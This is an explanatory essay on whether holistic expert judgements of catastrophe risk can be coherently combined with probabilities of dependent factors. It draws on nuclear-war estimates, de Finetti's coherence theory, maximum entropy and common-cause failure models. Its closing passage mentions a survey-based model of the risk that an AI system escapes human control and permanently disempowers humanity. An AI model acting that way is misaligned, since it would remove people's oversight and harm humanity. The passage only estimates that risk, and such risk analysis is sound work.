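# Can a holistic expert judgement of danger be combined with the probabilities of its interdependent factors?

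## What are the two kinds of judgement, and what would combining them require?

Risk analysts can estimate how likely common harmful events are, such as house fires, by counting past cases. For a catastrophe that has never happened, they have to rely on judgement. They can ask an expert how likely the catastrophe is as a whole, or they can split it into the events that would have to occur first, estimate the probability of each, and calculate the probability of the catastrophe from those estimates. The two methods often give different answers to what seems to be the same question. Some people who work on such dangers doubt that any defensible calculation can combine them, especially when the events depend on each other.

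### Nuclear war, assessed twice

In 2005 the office of US Senator Richard Lugar asked specialists in weapons proliferation and national security to estimate the probability of a nuclear attack anywhere in the world within ten years. Scouras (2021) reports in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* that the 79 answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent, with a mean of 29 percent and a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. The respondents gave only a figure, without the assumptions or reasoning behind it.

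Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, instead multiplied the probabilities of the steps that could lead to the use of a nuclear weapon. His calculation appears in a Stanford University course handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*. To simplify the problem, he considered only wars that begin with a crisis over Cuba. In the fifty years from 1960, he found three events that could have started such a crisis: the American missiles placed in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to reimpose a naval blockade of the island, and the American missile defence system for Eastern Europe. That is a rate of 6 percent a year. One of the three events led to a major crisis, so he put the chance of an event becoming a crisis at one third, which gives a 2 percent chance of a crisis each year. He then put the chance that a crisis ends in the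 use of a nuclear weapon at 10 to 50 percent, so his estimate for nuclear use arising from a Cuban crisis is between 0.2 and 1 percent a year.

If that rate held steady for a decade, the ten-year chance would be roughly 2 to 10 percent, well under the survey's mean of 29 percent. Both figures could be right, because the survey question covered any nuclear attack by anyone, including terrorists, while Hellman counted only one route to war and described his result as a lower bound.

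Hellman's calculation from parts relies on holistic judgements for its last number. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009), a news report on his analysis, describes that number as the hardest of the three to estimate, because no such crisis has yet ended in nuclear use. Hellman based it on the overall impressions of men who had been through the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about 1 percent, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, recalled no real risk of a nuclear exchange.

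Hellman discounted the two optimists, partly because neither had known that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes. Scouras is less sure that their ignorance justifies this. Kennedy did not know about the torpedoes either, and both he and Bundy could have imagined such incidents and allowed for them. An overall estimate doesn't come with a list of the factors behind it, so anyone adjusting it for a newly discovered factor has to guess whether the estimate already accounts for it.

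### The terms

A *holistic judgement* is an expert's single assessment of how likely or how serious a danger is, made without calculating it from parts. An example is Kennedy's "between one in three and even". A *factor* is an event or condition that contributes to a catastrophe, such as a crisis over Cuba in the case of nuclear war. A *component estimate* is the probability of the catastrophe calculated from estimates of its factors, such as Hellman's 0.2 to 1 percent a year.

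A holistic judgement can be a number, a word, as when an official calls the risk of war "low", or a symbol. The best-known symbol is the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for catastrophe. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) gives the present setting. The magazine's Science and Security Board sets the clock each year in consultation with a board of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) reports that the hands had moved forward four seconds, to the closest they have ever stood to midnight. Nobody knows what change in probability those four seconds represent. As Scouras points out, nobody has defined the clock's scale, so we can't tell whether ten minutes to midnight means half the danger of five. Since 2007 the clock has also covered climate change and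 developments in the life sciences, so the event it refers to has changed too.

One invented example illustrates the remaining terms, which come from probability theory. It uses Hellman's 2 percent for the chance of a crisis and 25 percent, a figure within his range, for the chance that a crisis leads to nuclear use. It also assumes a 0.5 percent chance each year that someone uses a nuclear weapon without such a crisis.

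| In a given year | Weapon used | No weapon used | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 0.5% | 1.5% | 2% |
| No crisis | 0.5% | 97.5% | 98% |
| Total | 1% | 99% | 100% |

The four inner cells are a *joint distribution*, which assigns a probability to every combination of the factors occurring or not. All the other probabilities can be calculated from them. The number of cells doubles with each added factor. Three factors need eight cells and ten need 1,024, so in practice nobody asks experts to fill them in one at a time.

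A *conditional probability* is the probability of one event given that another has occurred. The chance of nuclear use given a crisis is 25 percent, which is the 0.5 percent of years that have both divided by the 2 percent that have a crisis. In symbols, P(use | crisis) = P(crisis and use) / P(crisis). Rearranged, this gives the multiplication rule Hellman used, P(crisis and use) = P(crisis) × P(use | crisis). The rule extends to longer chains if each probability is conditional on all the steps before it.

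Two factors are *dependent* when one occurring changes the probability of the other. Here a crisis raises the chance of nuclear use from about half a percent to 25 percent. An analyst who overlooked this and multiplied the overall probability of a crisis, 2 percent, by that of nuclear use, 1 percent, would conclude that both occur in 0.02 percent of years, which is too low by a factor of 25. The US National Academies list exploring dependencies as one mark of a well-performed risk analysis.

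A set of probabilities is *coherent* if they can all belong to one joint distribution. Suppose an expert accepts the 2 percent and the 25 percent but also says that the overall chance of nuclear use is 0.3 percent a year. These three figures are incoherent because the route through a crisis alone accounts for 0.5 percent, and an event cannot be less likely than one of the ways it can happen. An overall figure of 1 percent would be coherent, because it leaves 0.5 percent for the other routes, as in the table.

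### What a combination needs

The two judgements must be about the same thing before any formula can combine them. In *Knowledge Integration*, the statistician Jane Booker's basic principle for combining evidence is that the pieces must share units and definitions. Published estimates of nuclear danger mostly don't. Some are per year, some per decade and some per crisis, and Kennedy gave his for war with the Soviet Union without saying that the war would be nuclear. Converting between estimates is sometimes easy but always requires assumptions. The physicist Richard Garwin put the probability of nuclear terrorism against an American or European city at 10 to 20 percent a year. The upper figure becomes nearly 90 percent over a decade, assuming the rate stays constant.

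Words and symbols also need to be translated into numbers, or at least into ranges. Combining the judgements then requires a joint distribution consistent with both, a rule for choosing among such distributions, and a reason to trust that rule. To claim that the two kinds of judgement cannot be combined is to claim that one of these three things is missing, and it matters a good deal which one.

The two judgements are *incompatible* when no joint distribution fits both. The expert who says 0.3 percent overall while accepting a 0.5 percent route has made incompatible judgements, and someone has to revise one of that expert's three numbers. Whether dependence between factors always causes incompatibility, or it arises only when people make a mistake, is a mathematical question with a definite answer.

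*Indeterminacy* is the opposite problem, in which many distributions fit the judgements and the judgements don't determine which one is right. Suppose an expert puts the overall chance of nuclear use at 1 percent a year, an analyst puts the chance of a crisis at 2 percent, and neither has an opinion about how the two are connected. Then the chance of nuclear use given a crisis could be anything from zero, if nuclear use never occurs with a crisis, to 50 percent, if it always does. A government deciding whether to spend its money on preventing crises needs to know where in that range the chance lies.

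Indeterminacy also arises when people try to repair an incoherent set of probabilities. The expert who put the overall risk at 0.3 percent could raise it to 0.5 percent, lower the chance of a crisis to 1.2 percent, or lower the chance of nuclear use in a crisis to 15 percent. Any of these would restore coherence, so probability theory doesn't determine which to choose, but the three changes have different implications for policy.

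*Uncheckability* is the problem that remains when a rule selects one distribution but nobody can find out whether the rule is reliable. If the expert says 1 percent a year and the analyst says 0.5, averaging gives 0.75, but it is hard to know whether such averages come closer to the truth than the expert or the analyst alone. Hellman, in his chapter of the book that Scouras edited, counted sixty-six years of nuclear deterrence without a nuclear war. A run that long had a probability of about 52 percent if the annual chance of war was a constant 1 percent, and about 72 percent if it was a constant 0.5 percent. The record therefore favours the lower figure only slightly. Weather forecasters, by contrast, can test their method on thousands of forecasts and see each result within a day.

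The later answers, on mathematics, dependence, accuracy and method, use these three terms because evidence against one meaning of the claim does not refute the others. For example, a theorem can disprove incompatibility without making any rule checkable. Better data on how crises escalate would reduce indeterminacy but would not help an expert whose numbers contradict each other.

### Who comes close to the claim, and who rejects it

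The claim has no single originator, and its strongest form is hard to find in print. Two statements come near it.

One group that built a probabilistic model of existential risk from AI wrote that merging an inside view with an outside view in any deep way seemed close to impossible. By an inside view they meant an argument that breaks the danger into causal steps, which makes it a component estimate. Their outside view included analogies with past events and surveys of expert opinion. It overlaps with holistic judgement but isn't the same, because a specialist's overall figure may well rest on a detailed picture of the causes. Their model does combine the two views, using weights that the user chooses, but they doubted that such a combination is a deep one. Their objection concerns indeterminacy, and perhaps uncheckability, rather than any contradiction between the probabilities.

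The other is Booker's, in the Johns Hopkins study of nuclear war risk. She finds that integrating tools are lacking for nuclear deterrence, and she traces the large uncertainties mainly to a lack of knowledge. Her subject is wider than the two kinds of judgement, since she wants to bring together history, theory and the opinions of experts from many fields. She also describes a set of methods and asks for research on better ones. She appears to regard the tools as unfinished, which gives little support to the view that they cannot exist.

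The subjective Bayesian disagrees with both views, holding that a probability is a degree of belief and that every judgement that guides action can be expressed as one. On this view, someone who calls a danger "low" is expressing a probability without giving the number. Choices can reveal that number. A government that pays a million dollars a year to remove a danger whose harm it values at a billion is acting as though the danger's annual chance were at least one in a thousand, even if its ministers say the chance can't be estimated. Enough choices of this kind would determine the figure. A person whose choices fit no coherent set of probabilities can be led to accept a combination of bets that loses money whatever happens.

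Once everything is a probability, the judgements can be combined using Bayes' theorem. For example, someone might start with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 99, and then learn that an analyst has produced an alarming component estimate. If such an estimate is three times as likely to appear when catastrophe is coming as when it isn't, the odds become 3 to 99 and the probability rises to about 2.9 percent. This method treats the analyst's estimate as evidence of known reliability, like a reading from a tested instrument.

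The factor of three is the weak point because it depends on how good the analyst is and how much of the analyst's evidence the first person had already used. For unprecedented catastrophes, both are matters of judgement. A Bayesian can fairly reply that these judgements are also degrees of belief and can be included in the calculation. This resolves the incompatibility for anyone willing to revise their beliefs, and the indeterminacy for each individual. But two Bayesians with different starting beliefs may still reach different answers, both coherent.

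The deeper disagreement is about how to represent ignorance. Booker expects the most common uncertainty about deterrence to be lack of knowledge, which she thinks probability theory was not designed to quantify. A Bayesian would represent the same ignorance by a distribution over a wide range of values. Scouras takes seriously the objection that no one can credibly estimate the probability that deterrence will fail, but thinks even a very wide estimate would be worth having because it would undermine the common confidence that the risk is low.

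## Does probability theory rule out combining them?

If anything makes a holistic judgement incompatible with the probabilities of its factors, the most likely cause is dependence between the factors. But the probabilities of dependent factors can be combined correctly, using a calculation that follows in a few lines from the definition of conditional probability. Many people conclude otherwise because they learn to multiply the probabilities of separate events, then learn that this is wrong when the events depend on each other.

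### How the parts determine the whole

Suppose that a catastrophe happens if and only if three factors, A, B and C, all occur. Write P(AB) for the probability that A and B both occur, and P(ABC) for the probability that all three do. The multiplication rule from the nuclear example gives

P(AB) = P(A) × P(B|A).

Applying the same rule to C, with "A and B" as the condition, gives

P(ABC) = P(AB) × P(C|AB).

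Replacing P(AB) by its value from the line above gives the *chain rule*:

P(ABC) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|AB).

The derivation doesn't assume independence. It only requires that the conditions, A and then AB, have probabilities above zero. Dependence affects only the numbers that go into the rule.

Some catastrophes can happen either with or without a given factor. Call such a catastrophe D. Every case of D either includes A or doesn't, so P(D) is the sum of the probabilities of those two cases. Rewriting each with the multiplication rule gives the *law of total probability*:

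P(D) = P(A) × P(D|A) + P(not A) × P(D|not A).

In the nuclear example, the two terms are the probabilities of nuclear use with a crisis and nuclear use without one. Each is 0.5 percent, so they add up to the overall 1 percent.

An expert with coherent beliefs therefore can't hold one probability for the whole and a different one implied by the parts. *Infinite Previsions and Finitely Additive Expectations* (2013), a technical paper on the foundations of probability, lists the underlying rule among the relationships that coherence requires: a conditional probability must equal the probability of both events divided by the probability of the condition. This rule connects the two judgements, so if an expert's overall figure differs from the product of the probabilities in that expert's own chain, at least one of the numbers must change for the expert's beliefs to be coherent.

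### Three factors and four answers

The chain rule requires conditional probabilities, but analysts often have only the overall, or *marginal*, probability of each factor. Suppose these are P(A) = 0.5, P(B) = 0.4 and P(C) = 0.3. The table gives four joint distributions with these marginals.

| Factors that occur | Never all three | Independent | Partly dependent | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (catastrophe) | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
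| A and B only | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| A and C only | 0 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0 |
| B and C only | 0 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0 |
| A only | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| B only | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0 |
| C only | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

Under independence, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06. In the partly dependent case, P(B|A) is 0.7 and P(C|AB) is 0.6, so the chain rule gives 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.21. The marginal for B is still 0.4 because P(B|not A) is only 0.1, as the law of total probability requires. In the nested case, C never happens without B, and B never happens without A.

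The outer columns show the extremes. All three factors can't occur together more often than the rarest of them does, so P(ABC) is at most 0.30. The lower limit depends on the chances that each factor fails to occur, which add up to 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.8. The chance that at least one fails can't exceed this sum, so P(ABC) must be at least 1 minus the sum. Here that is negative, so the lower limit is zero. These limits are called the *Fréchet bounds*, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. They are tighter when the factors are very likely. For example, three factors with a probability of 0.9 each must occur together at least 70 percent of the time.

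Now suppose that an expert who accepts the three marginals also makes a holistic judgement of 0.20. This is well inside the permitted range, although an analyst who assumed independence might think it a mistake because it is more than three times the product of the marginals. The judgement does commit the expert to strong dependence. A and B can't both occur more than 40 percent of the time, so C must occur at least half the time when they do, compared with 30 percent overall.

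The figures 0.06 and 0.20 do not conflict here because the factors are interdependent. If the factors were known to be independent, only 0.06 would be coherent.

A holistic judgement of 0.35, by contrast, makes the expert's beliefs incoherent whatever the dependence, because no joint distribution gives all three factors together a higher probability than C alone. A bettor could exploit this by selling the expert a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens, for $35, and buying from the expert a ticket that pays $100 if C occurs, for $30. The expert regards both prices as fair, but is now $5 down and will lose at least that much whatever happens. If the catastrophe happens, C has occurred too, and the two payments cancel. If C occurs without the catastrophe, the expert owes another $100. If C doesn't occur, neither ticket pays.

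In 1931 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that such a sure loss is possible exactly when a set of probabilities is incoherent. Mundici's *De Finetti for Mathematics Undergraduates* (2021) shows that the ordinary addition rule for probabilities follows from the requirement to avoid sure loss. The same mathematics appears in finance, where *arbitrage* means a combination of trades that can't lose. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) treats de Finetti's result and the basic theorem of asset pricing as one theorem, applied to beliefs and prices respectively.

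The bet works against a single person who holds all the numbers. When the 0.35 comes from an expert and the 0.30 from an analyst, neither person is incoherent, but they disagree, and at least one has to change a number before they can share a joint distribution. There are several rules for merging conflicting numbers, each with its own assumptions.

### De Finetti's theorem and the permitted range

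De Finetti also proved what is usually called the *fundamental theorem of prevision* ("prevision" was his word for an expected value, of which a probability is a special case). It describes what known probabilities imply for an unknown one. If the known probabilities are coherent, the values that someone could coherently give any further event form one unbroken range, including its endpoints. A value is in this range exactly when at least one joint distribution fits both it and the known probabilities. Sometimes the range is a single number.

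Mundici traces the problem to George Boole, who in 1854 described the aim of probability theory as finding the probability of one event from those of others connected with it. In the proof, each joint distribution is a point whose coordinates are the probabilities it gives to the possible combinations of events, and all the possible distributions form a solid shape with flat faces. Each known probability limits the distributions to a flat slice of this shape. The region where all the slices overlap is connected, so the probability of the further event, which is a sum of coordinates, takes every value between its smallest and largest in that region. If the known probabilities are incoherent, the slices have no point in common.

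A computer can find the two ends with a *linear program*, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum of unknowns that must satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. In the running example, the unknowns are the eight cells. None may be negative, and they must add up to 1. The four cells that include A must add up to 0.5, the four that include B to 0.4, and the four that include C to 0.3. Minimising the catastrophe cell gives 0 and maximising it gives 0.30, as before.

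The method also works when no simple formula is available. Capotorti, Lad and Sanfilippo (2017), in *Reassessing Accuracy Rates of Median Decisions*, take two events with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 and ask how likely it is that either both occur or neither does. The program gives a range from 0.10 to 0.50, whereas assuming independence would give 0.38.

Conditional probabilities fit into the same program, because P(B|A) = 0.7 means that the probabilities of the cells with both A and B add up to 0.7 times the total for the cells with A. In *The fundamental theorem of prevision*, Lad, Dickey and Rahman extended the theorem to accept upper and lower limits and comparisons as inputs. An analyst can therefore use the judgement of an expert who will say only that B is likelier than C, or that the overall danger is between 5 and 20 percent. The analyst can add a holistic judgement to the program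 as another constraint, alongside those for the factors.

People disagree about what a wide range of possible probabilities means. De Finetti thought it reflected missing information. *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision* (Vicig and Seidenfeld, 2011) translates remarks in which he denied that an event with such a range has an indeterminate probability, and said only that the probability "is not uniquely defined by the starting data we consider". He compared it to a triangle for which we know only the longest and shortest sides. The triangle has a definite area, but we know only that it lies between two limits.

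He also saw that imprecise inputs can produce a result too imprecise to be very useful. In an early example, the probability that a doctor visits a patient is between 0.80 and 0.95. If the doctor visits, the probability that the doctor heals the patient is between 0.25 and 0.40. The probability that both happen is therefore between 0.20 and 0.38.

Vicig and Seidenfeld are more willing to treat a range as the right final answer, at least when getting a precise number from someone would be unreliable or too expensive. The triangle analogy is weaker for beliefs than for areas, since an expert who has never thought about how A affects B may have no exact probability to measure. But on either view the range narrows as the expert supplies more judgements, so the dispute doesn't affect whether the two kinds of judgement can be combined.

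### How many numbers it takes

For n yes-or-no factors, the chain rule needs only n probabilities, because the analyst follows only the branch on which everything goes wrong. A full joint distribution has 2^n cells, and since they must add up to 1, the analyst has to estimate 2^n − 1 of them.

| Factors | One sequence | Each factor depends only on the one before | Full joint distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
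| 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 6 | 6 | 11 | 63 |
| 10 | 10 | 19 | 1,023 |

So few numbers are enough only if the sequence is the only route to catastrophe. Suppose instead that any two of the three factors can cause it. The catastrophe then covers the first four rows of the earlier table, and calculating its probability takes five of the seven numbers in the joint distribution. P(B|not A) is one of them, because B and C can cause the catastrophe without A. Real dangers usually have many routes, and an analyst who tries to include them all soon needs most of the joint distribution.

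The choice of routes also changes which holistic judgements are coherent. If any two factors are enough for a catastrophe, the linear program gives a coherent range of 0.10 to 0.60, and independence gives exactly 0.35. The expert whose 0.35 was incoherent when all three factors had to occur might have been thinking of a catastrophe that needs only two. Correcting the number before asking which routes the expert had in mind would be a mistake.

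A claim about how the factors depend on each other can reduce the number of probabilities needed. For example, an analyst might claim that A affects C only through B, so once we know whether B has occurred, learning about A doesn't change the probability of C. Three factors then need five probabilities instead of seven. If every factor depends directly only on the one before it, ten factors need 19. Analysts often draw such claims as a network of arrows between factors. Each missing arrow is an assumption about the world that someone has to defend.

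Oil companies face the same difficulty in practice. Montiel and Bickel (2013), in *Approximating Joint Probability Distributions Given Partial Information*, analyse a field with six possible well sites, where oil at one site makes oil at some of the others more likely. The full distribution requires 63 assessments, many of them conditional on several other wells, and the company judged this too difficult. It was willing to give the six marginal probabilities and the fifteen pairwise relations between wells. Infinitely many distributions fit those 21 numbers, and Montiel and Bickel sampled four million of them to see how much the best drilling plan depended on the missing information.

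A holistic judgement adds only one constraint, which usually isn't enough to determine the factors' joint distribution. Montiel and Bickel (2012), in *A Simulation-Based Approach to Decision Making with Partial Information*, note that each consistent and non-redundant equation removes one dimension from the set of possible distributions. If the marginals of two factors are known, one more number about their dependence determines the joint distribution. With three factors, the marginals leave four dimensions, and a holistic judgement reduces these to three. With ten factors, 1,012 dimensions remain after the judgement.

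For this reason a holistic judgement can be coherent and still give little guidance on what to do. The expert's 0.20 requires P(B|A) × P(C|AB) to equal 0.4, but P(B|A) could be anything from 0.4 to 0.8, and P(C|AB) anything from 0.5 to 1. If P(B|A) is 0.4, A does not make B more likely, but C is certain once both have happened. If P(B|A) is 0.8, B usually follows A, and C then has an even chance of happening. A government would want to spend its money differently in the two cases.

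### Can a rule choose the missing numbers?

One response to indeterminacy is a rule that selects one distribution from all those that fit. The best known is *maximum entropy*, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. It is the sum of each cell's probability times its natural logarithm, with the sign reversed. The rule selects the distribution with the highest entropy among those consistent with what is known, on the grounds that it adds as little as possible to the evidence. *Exploring the entropic region* (2025) explains that, for any fixed marginals, exactly one distribution has the highest entropy.

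If we know only the marginals, the maximum-entropy distribution is the independent one. The four columns of the earlier table have entropies of 1.37, 1.98, 1.60 and 1.17, and no other distribution with the same marginals reaches the independent column's 1.98. This is because the total entropy can't exceed the sum of the separate factors' entropies, and equals it only when the factors are independent. The maximum-entropy probability of catastrophe is therefore 0.06. If an expert says 0.20 and an analyst who multiplied the marginals says 0.06, they disagree about dependence, and a rule that assumes independence can't settle their disagreement.

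Statisticians who recommend the rule have often made only modest claims for this result. *Maximum Entropy for Hypothesis Formulation, Especially for Multidimensional Contingency Tables* (Good, 1963) treats the rule as a way to generate null hypotheses, which are starting assumptions to test against data, and supplies the significance tests. *Observational nonidentifiability, generalized likelihood and free energy* (2020) likewise describes the independent distribution as a null hypothesis and a starting point for better approximations.

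The link with independence extends beyond this calculation. *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference* (2018) derives rules of this kind from general axioms and finds that several measures of entropy satisfy them. Only the standard measure also meets the requirement that probabilities of separate systems multiply, so choosing it for that reason already makes independence the default. *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* (2021) presents a causal version, which builds the distribution one factor at a time, with causes before effects. Given only the marginals, it would also return 0.06, since learning about A can't make B more uncertain on average.

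Maximum entropy is more useful when experts have said something about dependence. In the oil example, every well loses money on average if drilled on its own, so a company that assumes independence drills nothing and earns nothing. Maximum entropy with the fifteen pairwise relations gives a drilling plan worth an expected $14.4 million. But the company had judged one well to be independent of each of the others taken singly, and under maximum entropy that well is never worth drilling. Under two other rules that Montiel and Bickel tested, which fit the same 21 numbers, it becomes worth drilling once enough of the other wells have struck oil. Nobody had asked the company's experts whether several successes together would make that well more promising, so the answer depended on the choice of rule.

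Something similar happens if we add the expert's 0.20 to the three marginals and maximise entropy. This gives a complete joint distribution that matches both the holistic judgement and the factors, so the two can be combined. It puts P(B|A) at about 0.54 and P(C|AB) at about 0.74, while the partly dependent column has 0.7 and 0.6 for the same quantities, with nearly the same overall danger. A reader might mistake the 0.54 for a finding about how A leads to B, when it comes entirely from the maximum-entropy rule.

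### What narrows the range

A better remedy for indeterminacy is to ask for more judgements, and a few well-chosen ones can be enough. Capotorti and colleagues show this in their main study, on X-ray diagnosis of asbestosis, a lung disease. Three specially trained radiologists read each film, and the diagnosis is positive if at least two say so. Previous analysts knew that 12 percent of the patients received a positive diagnosis and that 42 percent of those diagnoses were split two to one. They assumed that the readers' errors were independent and that each reader detects 82 percent of true cases. On those assumptions, the probability that a patient with a positive diagnosis has the disease is 0.961.

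Capotorti and colleagues dropped the assumption of independence. They assumed only that the readers were interchangeable and that certain orderings of probabilities held, such as one reader's positive finding in a sick patient making another's more likely. The probability could then be anything from 0 to 0.961, so the precise earlier figure depended almost entirely on assuming independence. Next they let each reader's accuracy, for both sick and healthy patients, lie anywhere between 82 and 90 percent, which gave a range from 0 to 0.793. Finally they added the judgement that a single reader's positive finding is right at least half the time, which an experienced oncologist had endorsed as a minimum. This narrowed the range to between 0.772 and 0.793.

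The same thing happens in the running example. Adding P(B|A) = 0.7 to the marginals leaves the range at 0 to 0.30. If an expert adds that C follows B 60 percent of the time, B and C occur together with a probability of 0.24, which becomes the new maximum for all three factors. A and B occur together with a probability of 0.35. Both pairs require B, which has a probability of only 0.40, so all three factors must occur together with a probability of at least 0.35 + 0.24 − 0.40 = 0.19. Two judgements about pairs have narrowed the range to between 0.19 and 0.24, although nobody has estimated how the three factors behave together. The holistic judgement of 0.20 is still within the range, but a judgement of 0.10, which was coherent with the marginals alone, no longer is.

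Probability theory therefore does not support the claim that dependence makes the two judgements incompatible. It does support the claim that they are often indeterminate, since the marginals and an overall figure rarely determine the joint distribution. In these examples, the missing information is how the factors are related. Experts can be asked for this, though how well they can estimate it is a separate question.

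## How much does dependence matter, and can experts estimate it?

Suppose a plant has two safety devices, either of which can prevent an accident, and each fails one time in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both devices fail together one time in a million. But if a tenth of each device's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a flood, they fail together about one time in ten thousand. This makes an accident about a hundred times more likely, even though each device is as reliable as before.

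### The beta factor

Engineers call such an event a *common cause failure*, and the simplest way to calculate its probability is the *beta-factor model*. Let Q be the probability that a device fails, here 0.001, and let β be the share of its failures that come from a shared cause, here 0.1. The analyst splits Q into failures that affect one device only and failures that affect both:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ = 0.0009 + 0.0001.

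Both devices fail if the shared cause strikes, which has a probability of 0.0001, or if each fails on its own. Failures that affect only one device are independent, so the probability of two at once is 0.0009 × 0.0009, or 0.00000081. The total probability is about 0.000101, and the shared cause contributes more than 99 percent of it.

| Devices | Chance that all fail, if independent | If β is 1% | If β is 10% |
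|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If the devices fail independently, adding a third makes the accident a thousand times less likely. If β is 10 percent, the third device lowers the probability by less than 1 percent, because the shared cause disables all three. The probability then depends on Q and β and hardly at all on the number of devices. Even if an analyst knows Q precisely, not knowing whether β is 1 or 10 percent leaves a ninefold uncertainty in the probability of an accident with two devices.

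A 1988 guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) traces shared failures to a root cause and a coupling mechanism that exposes several components to it. At one American plant, the valve motors in an emergency cooling system were too weak to open the valves against the pressure of the pumps. This design error was the root cause, and it disabled the whole system because the plant had used identical valves throughout and routine tests didn't reproduce the pressure of a real emergency. At the Peach Bottom plant in 1977, staff had fixed an earlier fault by connecting the compressed-air starters of two diesel generators to that of a third. When they later took the third out of service for maintenance, the other two lost their air supply, leaving the plant with one working generator out of four.

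Analysts can model a known connection like this directly as a conditional probability, and use the beta factor to cover the connections that nobody has written down.

With three or more devices, the beta-factor model also assumes that a shared cause always disables all of them. For its own plant models, the NRC therefore uses the *alpha-factor model*, which requires knowing how many components each recorded failure involved. Suppose that out of 100 events in groups of three devices, 95 involved one device, 4 involved two and 1 involved all three, and that Q is still 0.001. If the plant needs only one working device, the alpha-factor model gives a failure probability of about 1 in 100,000. The beta-factor model gives 1 in 20,000, five times as much, because it treats every shared failure as the loss of all three. If the plant needs two working devices, losing any two causes failure, and the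 beta-factor estimate is too low, at about 5.3 in 100,000 compared with 7.3 in 100,000 from the alpha-factor model.

Engineers still use the beta factor despite this. A literature review co-written by Punnekkat, of Mälardalen University in Sweden, describes it as the de facto standard because the international safety standard IEC 61508 includes it. The choice of model may not matter much, but analysts do need a good estimate of β. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) cites two benchmark exercises, one European and one Scandinavian, in which the choice of model made little difference as long as the analysts used a consistent set of data.

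For American reactors, estimates of how often failures are shared come from counting past events. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* draws on event reports and equipment-failure reports from the plants, and its 2020 update used the most recent fifteen years of reports. Ma, Atwood and Schroeder (2021) explain in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* that two analysts review every event, a risk analyst compares the results with experience, and outside specialists do a final review. They write that deciding what counts as a shared failure still takes engineering judgement, because analysts can interpret the same report differently. The laboratory stopped using events from before 1997 because shared failures had become much less common since 1980.

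Even these records mainly cover shared failures among similar components of one system, so the NRC usually models only those. In 1998, seals failed on both motor-driven and steam-driven pumps at the Sequoyah plant, which had two types of pump so that one problem would not disable both. The NRC advises its analysts not to model such failures explicitly, because the data are so thin that the result would add more uncertainty than information. For a first pass, the IAEA suggests using a beta factor of 0.1, which it calls "presumably conservative", and studying more closely only the systems where the result matters. For the factors behind a nuclear war or a loss of control over AI, there are no recorded shared failures to count, so any figure for their dependence has to come from experts.

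### When the estimates err together

β measures dependence between events, but the errors in an analyst's estimates can also be dependent. Suppose that the two devices have no shared cause of failure, but the analyst doesn't know how good this make of device is. It may fail with a probability of 0.0001 or 0.0019, and the two are equally likely, so the average is still 0.001. The probability that both fail is the average of the two squares, 0.00000181, which is 81 percent more than one in a million. Neither device affects the other. But if one fails, the analyst has evidence that the make is bad and should raise the estimate for the other.

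This effect is small for the devices but can be very large in a long chain of uncertain stages. Suppose a catastrophe requires six stages, and we trust two advisers equally. The optimist gives each stage a 10 percent chance if the earlier stages have happened, and the pessimist gives each one 99 percent. Multiplying each adviser's numbers gives a probability of catastrophe of one in a million for the optimist and about 94 percent for the pessimist. The average of these two totals is 47 percent. If we instead average the advisers' numbers at each stage, each stage gets 54.5 percent, and multiplying the six stages gives 2.6 percent.

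Both calculations use the same twelve probabilities, each correctly conditional on the earlier stages, so they already account for the dependence between the events. They differ in what they assume about the advisers' errors. Averaging stage by stage is equivalent to tossing a new coin at each stage to decide which adviser is right. Six tosses have 64 possible results, and the pessimist is right throughout in only one of them. In the other 63, the optimist is right at least once, and each time that cuts the probability to about a tenth of what it would have been. Averaging the totals is equivalent to tossing the coin once, so that the same adviser is right at every stage.

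A single toss is more plausible if the advisers disagree for one underlying reason, such as how hard they think the whole problem is. In that case, the stage-by-stage calculation is wrong to keep using 54.5 percent after stage 1. If stage 1 happens, we should put about 91 percent of our trust in the pessimist, who predicted it far better than the optimist did. The chance of stage 2 is then 91 percent. If stage 2 also happens, the chance of stage 3 is 98 percent, and it stays near 99 percent for each later stage. Multiplying the stage probabilities with these updates gives 47 percent again, so the chain rule agrees with the average of the totals once we let each stage change how much we trust each adviser.

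The correct figure may be in between. An analyst who thought the advisers' errors were equally likely to be fully shared or fully independent would get about 25 percent.

### Froolow's essay on AI risk

The two advisers come from a reader's comment on *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 essay by a health economist who writes as Froolow. The essay is about the risk that an AI system escapes human control and permanently disempowers humanity. Froolow adapted a six-stage model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith and asked 42 people interested in the subject for the probability of each stage, given that the earlier stages had happened. The average answers ranged from 57 to 97 percent, and their product was 18.7 percent. The same people's direct estimates of the overall risk averaged 23.2 percent.

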